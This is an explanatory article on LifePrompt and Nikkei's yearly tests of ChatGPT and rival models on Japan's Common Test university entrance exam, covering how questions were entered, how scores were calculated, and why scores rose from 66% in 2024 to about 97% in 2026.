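# LifePrompt and Nikkei's yearly tests of ChatGPT on Japan's national university entrance exam

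## What is the exam, and who gives it to AI models?

The Common Test for University Admissions is Japan's national university entrance exam. About half a million people apply each year to take it over two days in January. LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that helps businesses adopt artificial intelligence, gives the same questions to AI models, mainly OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The newspaper Nikkei joined LifePrompt for the January 2026 exam. On that exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 96.9 out of 100 across 15 subjects, according to Toyo Keizai Online's *The Overwhelming Ability of AI, as Shown by the Common Test*, compared with about 66% when the yearly tests began.

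ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by generating a continuation piece by piece. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or GPT-5.2 Thinking, is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The National Institute of Informatics (2025), in lecture slides on the method, lists a clear answer as one feature of a suitable problem. Exam questions with one correct answer fit this description well.

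A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that testers use to compare models. The Common Test can serve as one, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

### The Common Test

The National Center for University Entrance Examinations, a public agency, runs the exam jointly with the universities that use it. The education ministry's *Outline for the Common Test, Admissions Year Reiwa 9* (2025) makes the universities responsible for sending teaching staff to write the questions and for helping to run the exam. Every applicant in the main sitting gets the same questions on the same dates.

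According to the ministry's *Implementation Guidelines for the Common Test, Admissions Year Reiwa 8* (2025), the exam is meant to judge how far applicants have mastered the basics of high-school learning and to measure the abilities they need for university study. The ministry wants the questions to test thinking, judgement and expression as well as knowledge. The exam replaced the similar National Center Test in 2021.

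Applicants mark their answers on a sheet that a machine reads, and they write no essays. Most questions offer a list of options. In mathematics, applicants also enter the digits of results they worked out themselves. The number of options can change from year to year. Most questions in the Japanese paper had five until 2024 and four in 2025, according to *Looking Back on the 2025 Common Test* (2025) in the Benesse education magazine VIEW next. Someone who guessed blindly among four options would get about 25% of such questions right, so that score is not evidence of ability.

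The exam took its current form in January 2025, when it first followed the current national curriculum. Jiji Press's *Informatics Joins the Common Test from 2025* (2021) reported the Center's plan to cut the number of subjects from 30 to 21 and add informatics, which includes programming, as a new area. The marks below come from the official list in the Japan Association of National Universities' *Subjects and Question Formats of the 2026 Common Test* (2025), and the times from the Kyoto Institute of Technology's *2026 Common Test Timetable*.

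| Day | Area | Subjects on offer | Time | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 17 January 2026 | Geography, history and civics | 6, of which an applicant may take two | 60 minutes for one, 130 for two | 100 each |
| | Japanese | 1 | 90 minutes | 200 |
| | Foreign languages | 5 | 80 minutes, plus a 60-minute session for English listening | 200 |
| Sunday 18 January 2026 | Science | 5, of which an applicant may take two | 60 minutes for one, 130 for two | 100 each |
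| | Mathematics | 3, in two sessions | 70 minutes a session | 100 each |
| | Informatics | 1 | 60 minutes | 100 |

Applicants pick their subjects when they register, within certain rules. For example, they may not combine the civics and ethics paper with the civics, politics and economics paper, because the two overlap. The choice depends mostly on where they want to study. Hitotsuba High School's *Common Test Applications Move Online* (2025), a notice to pupils, warns them to check each university's admission guide, since universities require different numbers of areas and accept different subjects.

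Applicants to national and public universities typically take eight subjects in six areas, according to the publisher Obunsha's *2026 Common Test Averages, Interim Count* (2026). Five of these are Japanese, a foreign language, two mathematics papers and informatics. The other three come from science and from the group of geography, history and civics. The eight subjects carry 1,000 marks in total. In 2025, three test-preparation companies estimated that among applicants who took all eight, those applying for the humanities averaged 62.0% and those applying for the sciences averaged 63.3%.

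No applicant could fit the 15 subjects that GPT-5.2 Thinking took in 2026 into the exam timetable. A person who filled every session would finish with nine subjects, or ten if English listening counts separately. The model's 15-subject average therefore covers more subjects than the exam requires of anyone. LifePrompt's other headline figure is closer to a real applicant's result because it covers only the subjects usually taken by applicants to Human Sciences I, a highly competitive University of Tokyo programme.

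The January 2026 exam had 496,237 applicants, including 420,311 in their last year of school and 71,310 who had already left school, according to Obunsha's *Common Test Applicants Level with Last Year* (2025). About 464,000 people took it, including those who sat the make-up exam a week later, according to Obunsha's *The 2026 Common Test Results in Full* (2026). The results are used by 813 universities and junior colleges, according to *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*, a Kyodo news agency report carried by the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

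Each of these institutions decides how to use a score. At the national universities, the Common Test is normally the first of two stages. In 2026, their applicants could apply from 26 January to 4 February to at most two faculties, one in each of two rounds. The Japan Association of National Universities' *Guidelines for Selecting Entrants in 2026* (2024) set the universities' own exams to begin on 25 February for the first round and on or after 12 March for the second. These second-stage exams consist mostly of written answers.

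A faculty with too many applicants may use Common Test scores to decide who can sit its own exam. In the first round of 2025, 61 faculties at 36 national and public universities did this, eliminating 4,459 applicants, 893 of them at the University of Tokyo. A very high Common Test score therefore gives applicants to a university like Tokyo a strong start, but it isn't enough for admission.

The organisers release each question paper as its session ends, so testers can start running AI models on it the same afternoon. On the Saturday, the Japanese paper is available from 14:30 and the foreign-language papers from 16:40, according to Nagasaki Prefecture's *Applicants for the 2026 Common Test* (2025). LifePrompt had published its 2026 results by Tuesday 20 January, two days after the exam ended.

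### LifePrompt and its interest in the result

Satoshi Endo, an engineering graduate of the University of Tokyo, founded LifePrompt in 2023 and runs it. The company prepares clients' data for AI agents and builds the agents, which are programs that carry out tasks inside a client's own systems. The business directory Ipros also lists consulting, staff training and contract development among its services.

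Endo (2025), in *Organisations in the Age of AI and the Abilities to Acquire*, a set of slides for a Tokyo metropolitan education council, explained that the company chose entrance exams because they are a yardstick most Japanese people know. This is sensible, because a score on a specialist benchmark means little to a shop owner or a personnel manager, but many of them have sat this exam or its predecessor, or have watched their children prepare for it. The National Institute of Informatics had already started its Todai Robot Project on university entrance questions in 2011, and in 2016 it gave up the goal of admission to the University of Tokyo.

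LifePrompt has a commercial interest in high scores because it sells help with adopting the technology it tests. Endo openly makes this connection. Beneath the list of exam tests on the same slide, Endo says that anyone can now cheaply hire a mind of University of Tokyo standard. *ChatGPT Gets the Top Score in the Entrance Exams*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that after the company's 2026 tests on the written exams of Tokyo and Kyoto universities, Endo said companies would have to adopt AI with a view to the next 10 to 20 years of their business.

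LifePrompt's interest in the results calls for some care, but it is only a weak reason to disbelieve them. The questions are public and each has one official answer, so an inflated score would be easy to expose. LifePrompt also published unflattering results, including the 66% of 2024 and a failure in the University of Tokyo's own exam the same year. One could reply that a low starting point makes the later rise more striking and therefore more marketable. The tester has more room to influence the scores through the choice of models and subjects, the instructions given with the questions, and the number of attempts, since an official answer key provides no check on those choices.

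### What Nikkei's arrival changed

Nikkei, Japan's leading business newspaper, had covered LifePrompt before, and Endo names it first among the media in which he had appeared. In January 2026 Nikkei became a partner in the test, which Toyo Keizai Online calls a joint verification by the two companies. GMT8 Press's *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026), a summary of Nikkei's 20 January report, describes a test of several models, including GPT-5.2 Thinking and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, in 15 subjects. Kyodo's account of the same results mentions only LifePrompt and ChatGPT, as does bne IntelliNews's *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026), which draws on Kyodo. Readers of the English-language coverage could easily miss Nikkei's role.

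Unlike LifePrompt, Nikkei is not an AI consulting business, so it does not have the same stake in the results. Its involvement still did not make the test an independent audit, because Nikkei helped carry out the test as well as reporting on it, and it is unclear how much of the work it did. There is no good reason to think Nikkei chose the models or the number of subjects.

In April 2026, Nikkei published another study with LifePrompt and Kawaijuku, a large chain of cram schools. This one used the University of Tokyo's own exam instead of the Common Test, Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*.

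### When the tests began

Accounts differ on the year the tests began. In the October 2025 slides, Endo lists three runs on the Common Test, in July 2023, January 2024 and January 2025, and two on the University of Tokyo's exam, in March 2024 and March 2025. Kyodo reports that the company has run the tests "since 2024", while Toyo Keizai Online reports that it has run them every year since fiscal 2023.

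Most of the disagreement comes from the Japanese fiscal year, which runs from April to March. January 2024 falls in fiscal 2023, so the two press accounts agree if both count from the January 2024 run. They appear to, since Kyodo gives 66% as the result for 2024 and Toyo Keizai Online gives about 66% as the starting point of a two-year rise.

The July 2023 run also falls in fiscal 2023, but Kyodo's starting date excludes it. No Common Test takes place in July, so LifePrompt must have used an exam that was already public, most likely the one held on 14 and 15 January 2023. Kyodo may have counted only the runs on a new exam, or LifePrompt itself may treat the July run as a trial.

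The exams' official names can also cause confusion, because the ministry labels each exam by the year in which successful applicants enter university. The January 2026 exam is therefore labeled Reiwa 8 (2026), although it took place in fiscal 2025. Japanese uses the same word, *nendo*, for both admissions and fiscal years, and Toyo Keizai Online uses it in both senses in one article. A reader who took the article's "2023" for an admissions year would think it meant the January 2023 exam, and the dates would no longer match the two-year rise.

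| LifePrompt's run | Exam | Fiscal year of the run | Admissions year of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Probably January 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| January 2024 | January 2024 | 2023 | 2024 |
| January 2025 | January 2025 | 2024 | 2025 |
| January 2026, with Nikkei | January 2026 | 2025 | 2026 |

The safest label is the exam year, the calendar year in which people sat the exam. The 2026 exam, for example, was held on 17 and 18 January 2026. The Common Test is normally held on the first Saturday on or after 13 January and the next day, so the next one should be on 16 and 17 January 2027.

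## How are the questions given to the models, and how are the answers scored?

Once a question paper is released, the tester puts it into a form the model can read and sends it with instructions. The tester then compares the model's answers with the official key and adds up the marks.

### From the question paper to the model's answer

A tester can enter an exam paper as text or as images. Text gives the model every character exactly, but it can't include a map or a graph. Someone has to describe the figure in words, and a good description may do much of the interpretation that the question is meant to test. An image keeps the whole page, but the model may misread it.

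The Japanese paper is difficult to present as either text or images. Its passages run in vertical columns from right to left. Software that extracts the text can put the columns in the wrong order, mix the small pronunciation glosses into the sentences, and drop the sidelines that mark the phrase a question is about. The classical Chinese passage also has tiny marks that show Japanese readers the order in which to read the characters. A tester who uses text has to repair all of this by hand. Using images avoids the repairs, but the model then has to follow the columns and pick out the marks itself.

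LifePrompt converted the questions from the 2026 second-stage exams of Tokyo and Kyoto universities into image data and fed them to GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (2026). Teachers from Kawaijuku marked the answers because they included essays. For the Common Test, Kyodo reports only that ChatGPT took it and that LifePrompt totalled the scores, and does not mention images.

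LifePrompt probably used images for the 2026 Common Test as well, since it was testing the same model in the same season. Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper that summarised Nikkei's article of 20 January, reports that the models had trouble telling apart the colours of the 47 prefectures on a map, and with questions that combined maps and graphs. This suggests that the models received the maps.

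The method may have differed in earlier years. Kyodo and Segye Ilbo both cite the 2024 and 2025 results, but neither explains how LifePrompt gave the models those exams.

The press accounts also do not explain how LifePrompt handled English listening, although the 2026 score suggests that the test included it. Segye Ilbo gives ChatGPT's English result as 96.5%. *Accuracy by Question in the 2025 Common Test* (Ishii, 2025), a data set from the publisher Obunsha, shows that every question in the 2025 English papers carried a whole number of marks. If the same was true in 2026, a single attempt at the 100-mark reading paper could not have produced a half mark. Reading and listening together carry 200 marks, and 193 out of 200 is 96.5%. Averaging two attempts at the reading paper could also produce the half mark, so the inclusion of listening is likely but not certain.

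If listening counted toward the score, the model may have received either the recording or a written script. A script would make the listening paper a second reading test, and the model could reread it freely, while applicants hear each recording only once or twice.

The tester gives the model the exam paper and a prompt containing written instructions. For most subjects the prompt can be short, because the answer is the number of an option. Mathematics needs more explanation, since applicants fill labelled boxes with one digit or sign each. In one question of the 2025 paper in Mathematics II, B and C, the first box took a minus sign and the second a 1. A model that replies "−1" has solved the problem, so the tester can fill in the boxes without helping it. If a model wavers between two options, the tester needs a rule, fixed in advance, on whether to count the reply as wrong or ask again.

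The first three sections of that mathematics paper were compulsory, and applicants chose three of the remaining four. Applicants make this choice before knowing their marks, but a tester could have a model answer all four optional sections and count the best three, which would hide a mistake in the fourth. ChatGPT got full marks in this subject in 2026, but the press accounts do not specify which sections it answered.

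### Search, code and time limits

According to Kyodo's report in the Inquirer, LifePrompt blocked ChatGPT's access to search engines in 2026, and the model answered "using only data stored in itself". That phrase is loose, because a language model generates its answers from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training and from what the tester sends it, not by opening stored documents.

Web search had to be blocked because solutions to a national exam circulate online soon after each session, and LifePrompt ran its tests within days. A model with a working search tool could have found and copied the answers, and its score would then have measured how well it searches.

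With search blocked, a model can still use what it learned in training. That is fair when it uses ordinary school knowledge, since applicants do the same. It would be a problem if the training data included the exam questions themselves, which is known as contamination, but a newly written exam makes this unlikely.

Kyodo does not explain how the models were blocked from searching. The testers could have switched off the search tool, or they could have only told the models not to use it, which would have left it available. The word "blocked" fits the first better. Kyodo mentions the block right after saying that LifePrompt has run the tests since 2024, so it could have applied to every run or only to the latest.

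Whether the model could run code is a separate question from whether it could visit websites, because ChatGPT can write a short program, run it and use the result in its answer without visiting a website. In an exam, a program could count every case in a probability question, check the output of a procedure in informatics or enlarge part of a page image. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* says the model is better than its predecessors at writing code, perceiving images and using tools, so permission to run code could have affected the score.

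Neither Kyodo nor Segye Ilbo reports whether LifePrompt let ChatGPT run code. Kyodo's remark about stored data doesn't settle the question, because a calculation brings in no outside data and the remark could also describe a test with code. The full marks in mathematics and informatics therefore show what ChatGPT can do as a product, but may not show what the language model can do unaided.

Jung (2026) was more open on this point in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, a newspaper comparison of three AI services on South Korea's university entrance exam. Jung warned that the test was not a controlled ranking, because timings, settings and tool use differed. A paid Claude model answered all 46 mathematics questions correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT got 32. The comparison can't separate the effect of tools from that of the models themselves, but readers at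 least know that both could have affected the scores.

Segye Ilbo reports that the models worked within the time limits of the real exam. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude finished their fastest subject in four minutes and needed at most 20 minutes for mathematics or Japanese. ChatGPT took two to three times as long, which puts its slowest papers at between 40 and 60 minutes. The limits are 70 minutes for a mathematics paper and 90 for Japanese.

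On those figures, ChatGPT probably lost no marks because of the time limit. The limit also doesn't make the conditions equal to a person's, because a model's speed depends on the computers that run it, and a tester can send several questions at once in separate conversations. It also matters who measures the time. In Jung's test, the time of under five minutes was the model's own estimate. Segye Ilbo does not report how LifePrompt and Nikkei measured their times, or whether they included the time spent entering pages.

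### Marking against the official key

The key gives the correct answer to each question and the marks it carries. For most questions the tester only has to compare two numbers, but some have special rules. The 2025 papers in Ishii's data contain several kinds:

- In English reading, one question asked for four answers, numbered 9 to 12, and gave 3 marks only if all four were right. Three correct answers out of four earned nothing.
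- In another English question, the two correct options counted in either order.
- In Mathematics I and A, one answer counted only if the applicant had also got a group of earlier answers right.
- In the civics and ethics paper, either of two options could be right for one answer, and the choice determined the correct option for the next.

A program that compared a model's answers with the key one by one and ignored these rules would get the total wrong. LifePrompt added up the models' marks itself, which requires care but very little judgement.

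The results can be given as two different percentages, which press reports often confuse. The score rate is the marks won divided by the marks available. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The two are equal for a single ordinary question answered by a group of people. If 60% of applicants get it right, the group wins 60% of the marks available.

Score rate and accuracy can differ when a question gives partial marks. A question in the 2025 basic biology paper asked for two options and gave 2 marks for each. A model that picks one correct option and one wrong one gets 2 of the 4 marks, so its score rate on the question is 50%, but its accuracy is zero because Ishii counts only completely correct answers. Among the applicants, the score rate on this question was 76.82% and the accuracy was 58.70%, so about 36% of them chose exactly one of the two correct options.

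Over a whole paper, the two figures can also differ because questions carry different marks. The 2025 Japanese paper had 38 answers worth between 2 and 8 marks each, for a total of 200. A model that missed three 2-mark answers would score 194, or 97%. If it missed three 8-mark answers instead, it would score 176, or 88%. In both cases, its accuracy would be 35 out of 38, or about 92%.

For a large group of people, these differences mostly cancel out. The average score in the 2025 Japanese paper was 126.67 out of 200, a score rate of 63.3%, while the average accuracy over its questions was 64.11%. The differences may not cancel out for a single model that makes a few mistakes, and its score rate and accuracy are certain to agree only at full marks.

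Reports on LifePrompt's tests mostly describe the results as "accuracy". ReseMom (2025), a Japanese education news site, reported that ChatGPT's accuracy on the 2025 exam had passed 90%, up 24.4 points in a year. Kyodo and Segye Ilbo use the same term for the 97% result in 2026. That figure is almost certainly based on marks, because GMT8 Press, citing Nikkei's article, reports an average of 96.9 after each subject was converted to a 100-point scale. "Accuracy" in these headlines is therefore best read as the share of available marks earned.

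### Two measures that both gave 97%

The press reported two overall scores from LifePrompt and Nikkei's tests. For the subject average, the testers convert each of the 15 subject scores to a 100-point scale and take the mean, so Japanese, with 200 marks, counts the same as informatics, with 100. The Human Sciences I total is the percentage of available marks earned across the usual subjects for that University of Tokyo programme. bne IntelliNews and Kyodo give 97% for the subject average, and Kyodo also gives 97% for the Human Sciences I subjects.

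Despite this agreement, the two measures are not interchangeable. Suppose a model scores 90% in Japanese and 100% in everything else. Its subject average is 1,490 divided by 15, or 99.33. The Human Sciences I total covers eight subjects and 1,000 marks, with 200 each for Japanese and English and 100 each for the other six. The model loses 20 marks in Japanese, so its total is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%.

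The 1.33-point gap arises because the total covers fewer subjects, so each one counts for more, and because it gives Japanese double weight. The table separates these two effects by applying each weighting to each set of subjects.

| Subjects counted | Every subject weighted equally | Weighted by real marks |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 99.33% (the subject average) | 98.82% |
| The 8 a Human Sciences I applicant takes | 98.75% | 98.00% (the Human Sciences I total) |

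A low score in an optional subject affects the total only if that subject is counted. If the same model scored 90% in geography and 100% in every other subject, its subject average would again be 99.33. Its Human Sciences I total would be 99% if geography were one of the eight subjects counted and 100% if it were not. Humanities applicants normally take two subjects from geography, history and civics, so whoever calculates the total must choose which two to count.

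The choice of the two subjects affected the 2026 total. Segye Ilbo reports that ChatGPT scored 90% in Japanese, 96.5% in English, 91% in geography and 97% in Japanese history. With geography and Japanese history as the two chosen subjects, and full marks in the other four, the total would be 961 out of 1,000, or 96%. LifePrompt reported 97%. Replacing geography with politics and economics, where ChatGPT got full marks, would raise the total to 970. If LifePrompt used the exam's own marks, it therefore probably counted a stronger pair than geography and Japanese history.

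Choosing subjects is not improper in itself, since applicants also choose the ones that suit them. But applicants choose months before the exam, while a tester who chooses after seeing the results can always pick the pair with the highest scores. Using the same list of subjects every year would remove the doubt, but none of the press accounts gives such a list.

The 2024 total was also made up differently. Before the exam included informatics, applicants to national universities typically took subjects worth 900 marks in five areas, according to Benesse. Japanese has since gone from 22% of the total to 20%.

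The Human Sciences I total is more comparable to a real applicant's result, but the subject average better shows how evenly a model performs across the curriculum, and it does not depend on which options the tester picks. The yearly series uses the total, since Kyodo gives 66% for 2024 and 91% for 2025 as results on the Human Sciences I subjects. Segye Ilbo mistakenly lists those two figures alongside the 15-subject average for 2026. This makes no difference for 2026, because both measures round to 97%, but it could mislead readers in a year when they differ.

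### Details missing from the press accounts

Kyodo, Segye Ilbo and GMT8 Press also leave out several details that another tester would need to repeat the 2026 run exactly. LifePrompt or Nikkei may have recorded some of them elsewhere.

- **The exact prompt.** It is unclear whether all three models received the same wording, and whether they got a whole paper at once or one question at a time. A long paper in a single message leaves more room for skipped questions and misplaced answers.
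- **The number of runs.** A language model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. A score from one attempt, an average of several and the best of several are three different results, and the accounts do not identify which one LifePrompt reported.
- **The model settings.** "GPT-5.2 Thinking" identifies the model but not how much reasoning the tester allowed it before each answer. Even the version can be uncertain. For the April study of the University of Tokyo's exam, Asia Business Daily names Google's model as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while the January accounts call it Gemini 3.0 Pro.
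- **The full answer logs.** A list of the model's answers, question by question, would let any reader mark the papers again with the official key and check the 96.9. It would also settle which optional mathematics sections ChatGPT answered and whether English included listening. Without the logs, an outsider can give the same papers to the same model, but a different score would not reveal whether LifePrompt had made a mistake or the model had simply answered differently.

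## How did the scores change from 2023 to 2025?

On the subjects that a Human Sciences I applicant usually takes, ChatGPT's score rose from 66% in January 2024 to 91% in January 2025. It rose only about six more points the next year. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between the 2024 and 2025 exams, and they are the most likely cause of most of the larger rise, although LifePrompt's tests could not isolate their effect.

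### July 2023

The first run on Endo's list was in July 2023, but the list gives no score for it. The press accounts begin with January 2024, so there are no figures showing whether scores improved in the six months before that.

It is also uncertain which model LifePrompt used. In July 2023 the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, while paying users could choose GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. LifePrompt probably chose GPT-4 to show what AI could do, but this is a guess.

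The choice of model would have made a large difference. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) compared several OpenAI models on questions from a Spanish university entrance exam, in Spanish and in English. It scored them with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses so that blind guessing gives about 0 and a perfect paper gives 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.55 in one language and 0.60 in the other, while GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.78 and 0.76.

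ChatGPT also could not read images in July 2023, because OpenAI didn't add that feature until the autumn. LifePrompt must have described the maps and graphs in words or left out the questions that used them.

### January 2024

Three models took the 2024 exam. ChatGPT scored 66%, Anthropic's Claude 51% and Google's Gemini 43%, according to Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper that reported on Nikkei's January 2026 article.

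Dong-A Ilbo does not give the model versions. OpenAI's best model in January 2024 was GPT-4, in its original or Turbo form. Segye Ilbo's *ChatGPT Faces the University of Tokyo Exam* says LifePrompt tested ChatGPT-4 on that university's own exam in 2024. That test took place in March, only two months after the Common Test, so LifePrompt most likely used GPT-4 for both. Anthropic's newest model in January was Claude 2.1. Google did not rename its Bard chatbot Gemini until February, so Dong-A Ilbo uses the later name.

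The 66% figure is best read as the total for Human Sciences I, since Kyodo's report in the Inquirer ties it to those subjects, although Dong-A Ilbo calls it accuracy. Dong-A Ilbo lists the Google and Anthropic scores next to ChatGPT's, which suggests they use the same measure.

In 2024, ChatGPT already scored slightly higher than the average applicant. Test-preparation companies estimated the 2025 average for humanities applicants at 62.0%, which Benesse reported was higher than the year before. The 2024 average was therefore below 62.0%, at least four points lower than ChatGPT's score. The Google and Anthropic models probably scored below the average, which would have had to be unusually low for either to match it.

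### January 2025

A year later, ReseMom reported a score above 90%, up 24.4 points. Kyodo gives the 2025 score as 91%, again for the Human Sciences I subjects. If these figures use the same measure and the press rounded to the nearest whole number, the 2024 score must have been between about 66.1% and 66.5%, and the 2025 score between about 90.5% and 90.9%.

The change looks even larger in terms of marks lost. ChatGPT lost about 303 of 900 marks in 2024 and about 93 of 1,000 in 2025, when the addition of informatics raised the total. The share of marks lost fell from 34% to 9%, or by almost three quarters.

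The model was almost certainly o1. Segye Ilbo names o1 as the model LifePrompt tested on the University of Tokyo's exam in March 2025. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024 and its successor, o3, on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*), so o3 was not yet available in January. It is unclear whether LifePrompt used the ordinary o1 or o1-pro, which worked longer on each answer and came with a more expensive subscription.

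Dong-A Ilbo gives no 2025 scores for Google or Anthropic, so it is unclear whether their models improved as suddenly as OpenAI's or more gradually before both reached 91% in 2026.

| Run | Model | Score | Measure | Estimated human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Probably GPT-4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| January 2024 | ChatGPT, most likely GPT-4 | 66% | Human Sciences I total | Below 62.0% |
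| January 2024 | Anthropic's model, probably Claude 2 or 2.1 | 51% | Probably Human Sciences I total | Below 62.0% |
| January 2024 | Google's model, then called Bard | 43% | Probably Human Sciences I total | Below 62.0% |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT, almost certainly o1 | 91% | Human Sciences I total | 62.0% |

The human averages cover humanities applicants to all national and public universities who took the full set of subjects. Applicants to Human Sciences I score much higher, so the 2025 lead of about 29 points is over the average humanities applicant, not over applicants to that programme.

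### Which subjects produced the rise?

Dong-A Ilbo and Segye Ilbo give subject scores only for 2026. For the earlier years, the best evidence comes from other tests of the same generation of models.

GPT-4's results varied widely between subjects on China's university entrance exam, the gaokao. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (2023) found that it scored more than 70% in English, biology and geography, but less than 40% in mathematics and physics. The paper suggests this is because languages mostly require a model to understand and summarise text, while mathematics and physics require logic and calculation. It also suggests that the training data may have covered some subjects more fully than others.

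GPT-4 Turbo had a similar gap on the Spanish exam. Its kappa was between 0.50 and 0.57 in the three mathematics papers, compared with at least 0.83 in psychology and at least 0.94 in computing. On four-option questions, a kappa of 0.50 means the model got about 62% right. It also scored fairly low in Spanish language, at 0.69 and 0.67, so a paper on a country's own language could be hard for GPT-4 even when it wrote that language fluently.

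In English reading, by contrast, GPT-4 had little room to improve. With carefully tuned prompts, it averaged 91.3 out of 100 on three Common Test papers from 2021 and 2022, making about three errors per paper. This agrees with the Chinese result.

Mathematics is therefore the most likely subject for a large gain, but it cannot explain the whole rise. The two mathematics papers carried 200 of the 900 marks in 2024, so even a jump from zero to full marks would have added only about 22 percentage points to the total, which rose by 24.4.

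A rough calculation shows how much scores in the other subjects must have improved. Suppose GPT-4 got 40% in mathematics, the upper limit of its result on the Chinese exam, and 90% in English. It would have lost 120 marks in mathematics and 20 in English. The other 163 lost marks would have come from Japanese, science, and the two papers in geography, history and civics. These subjects carried 500 marks, so GPT-4 would have scored about 67% in them.

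In 2025, o1 lost about 93 marks. Even if it had lost them all in the subjects that depend mostly on reading and factual knowledge, it would still have scored 81% in those subjects. On these assumptions, the score there rose by at least 14 points. The assumed mathematics score comes from a Chinese exam and the assumed English score from older papers, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the conclusion that the improvement was broad.

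Japanese probably accounted for much of the gain because it carries 200 marks, twice as many as any single science or history paper. But it was still ChatGPT's weakest subject in 2026, so it is unlikely to have reached the level of mathematics in 2025.

The sciences' contribution to the change is harder to judge. GPT-4 did badly in physics on the Chinese exam, and a reasoning model would probably do much better. But humanities applicants usually take two basic science papers worth 50 marks each rather than the full physics paper, so a large improvement in physics might not have affected LifePrompt's yearly figure.

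### Typical errors of the 2024 models

Dong-A Ilbo does not describe the mistakes behind the 66%. Models of that generation commonly made two kinds of mistakes, and both would have lost many points on the Common Test.

The first was a slip in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a question asks for the lowest point of the curve y = x² − 6x + 5. Rewriting the right-hand side as (x − 3)² − 4 correctly puts the lowest point at (3, −4). A model that forgets to subtract 9 gets (x − 3)² + 5 and puts the point at (3, 5). If the next question asks how often the curve crosses the horizontal axis, the model will then answer "never" instead of "twice". Common Test mathematics questions often build on each other, so one slip could lose a model the marks for several boxes even if all its later reasoning was sound.

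The second problem was misreading figures. A model might know the climate of every city in a geography question and still lose the marks because it matched a line on the graph to the wrong label. It could then explain the wrong option fluently and sensibly. The 2026 geography results suggest that this problem had shrunk but not disappeared.

### What changed between GPT-4 and o1

The two models differ mainly in what they generate before the answer. Slides on generative AI from Saga University (2025) show an ordinary model such as GPT-4o going directly from the prompt to the output. A reasoning model such as o1 is trained further to write out its working first, which is often called a chain of thought.

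OpenAI used reinforcement learning for this further training. It has not published the full details for o1, but the general method works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes several attempts at a solution.
2. A program compares the final answer of each attempt with the correct one. Nobody has to mark the working.
3. The training adjusts the model so that the kinds of working that led to correct answers become more likely.
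4. The process repeats over a very large number of problems.

Models trained like this tend to write longer working, check intermediate results more often, and try another approach when one fails. People don't need to write example solutions to teach these habits, because rewarding correct answers is enough to favour them.

The longer working helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it generates. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can use them in later steps instead of having to do all the work in the step where it gives the option number.

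Small improvements in reliability also compound over a long problem. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the steps of a ten-step question right only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 90%. A model that corrects most of its own errors can therefore do much better on long questions without any more mathematical knowledge.

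GPT-4 could also write out its working if the user asked for it. Saga University describes reasoning models as AI that can do its own prompt engineering, meaning that they no longer need the user to prompt them to work carefully. Some of o1's advantage in LifePrompt's tests may therefore have come from the 2024 instructions. If those asked only for the option number, GPT-4 would have scored lower than it could have.

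The models also got better at reading images. GPT-4 could accept images by January 2024, but it often misread small labels, dense tables and overlapping lines. The full version of o1 also accepted images and could work through what it had read before answering. This would have helped most in geography and science, where many questions depend on a figure. It would also have helped in Japanese if LifePrompt entered those pages as images.

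### How much could each change explain?

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together were probably the largest cause of the improvement. Their effects are hard to separate even in principle, because the training makes the long reasoning useful. If GPT-4 got 40% in mathematics and o1 got full marks, mathematics alone would account for about 13 of the 24.4 points gained. Careful reasoning would also have helped with science calculations and with the many questions that ask applicants to compare several statements with a passage.

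Without knowing which questions the 2024 models missed, it is harder to estimate how much of the rise came from better image reading. It could not have helped with text-only questions, except where the page itself was an image. It plausibly explains part of the rise in geography and science, but probably not most of the rise in mathematics, where the calculation was usually harder than reading the question.

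A third possibility is that o1 was built on a better general language model. Segye Ilbo's report on the 2026 Common Test gives a similar explanation, attributing the yearly rise to more training data. The Spanish results suggest that general progress of this kind had a limited effect. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo but had no reasoning training like o1's, and the two had almost the same average. GPT-4o scored higher in literature, at 0.81 and 0.82 compared with 0.72 and 0.74, but was no better overall in mathematics. General progress might therefore explain some of the gain in Japanese, but probably not the gain in mathematics.

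bne IntelliNews credits advances in processing speed and reading comprehension for the improvement in mathematics, in its report on the 2026 results. Reading comprehension is a reasonable part of the explanation, since Common Test mathematics questions can be long and wordy. Speed is not, except in the sense that faster computers make long working affordable. Reasoning models usually take longer to answer than ordinary ones, and OpenAI itself describes its o-series as trained to think for longer before responding.

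The model, the exam and possibly the instructions all changed at once, so the yearly scores can't be used to separate their effects. It would have been better to test both GPT-4o and o1 on the 2025 exam with the same instructions. Running both models again with written descriptions in place of the figures would then have shown how much of the difference between their scores depended on reading images.

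## Where did ChatGPT get full marks in 2026, and where did it lose marks?

On the exam of 17 and 18 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in nine of 15 subjects and averaged 96.9. It lost about 46.5 points in the other six, including 19 in Japanese and geography and probably about 20 in two subjects whose scores were not reported.

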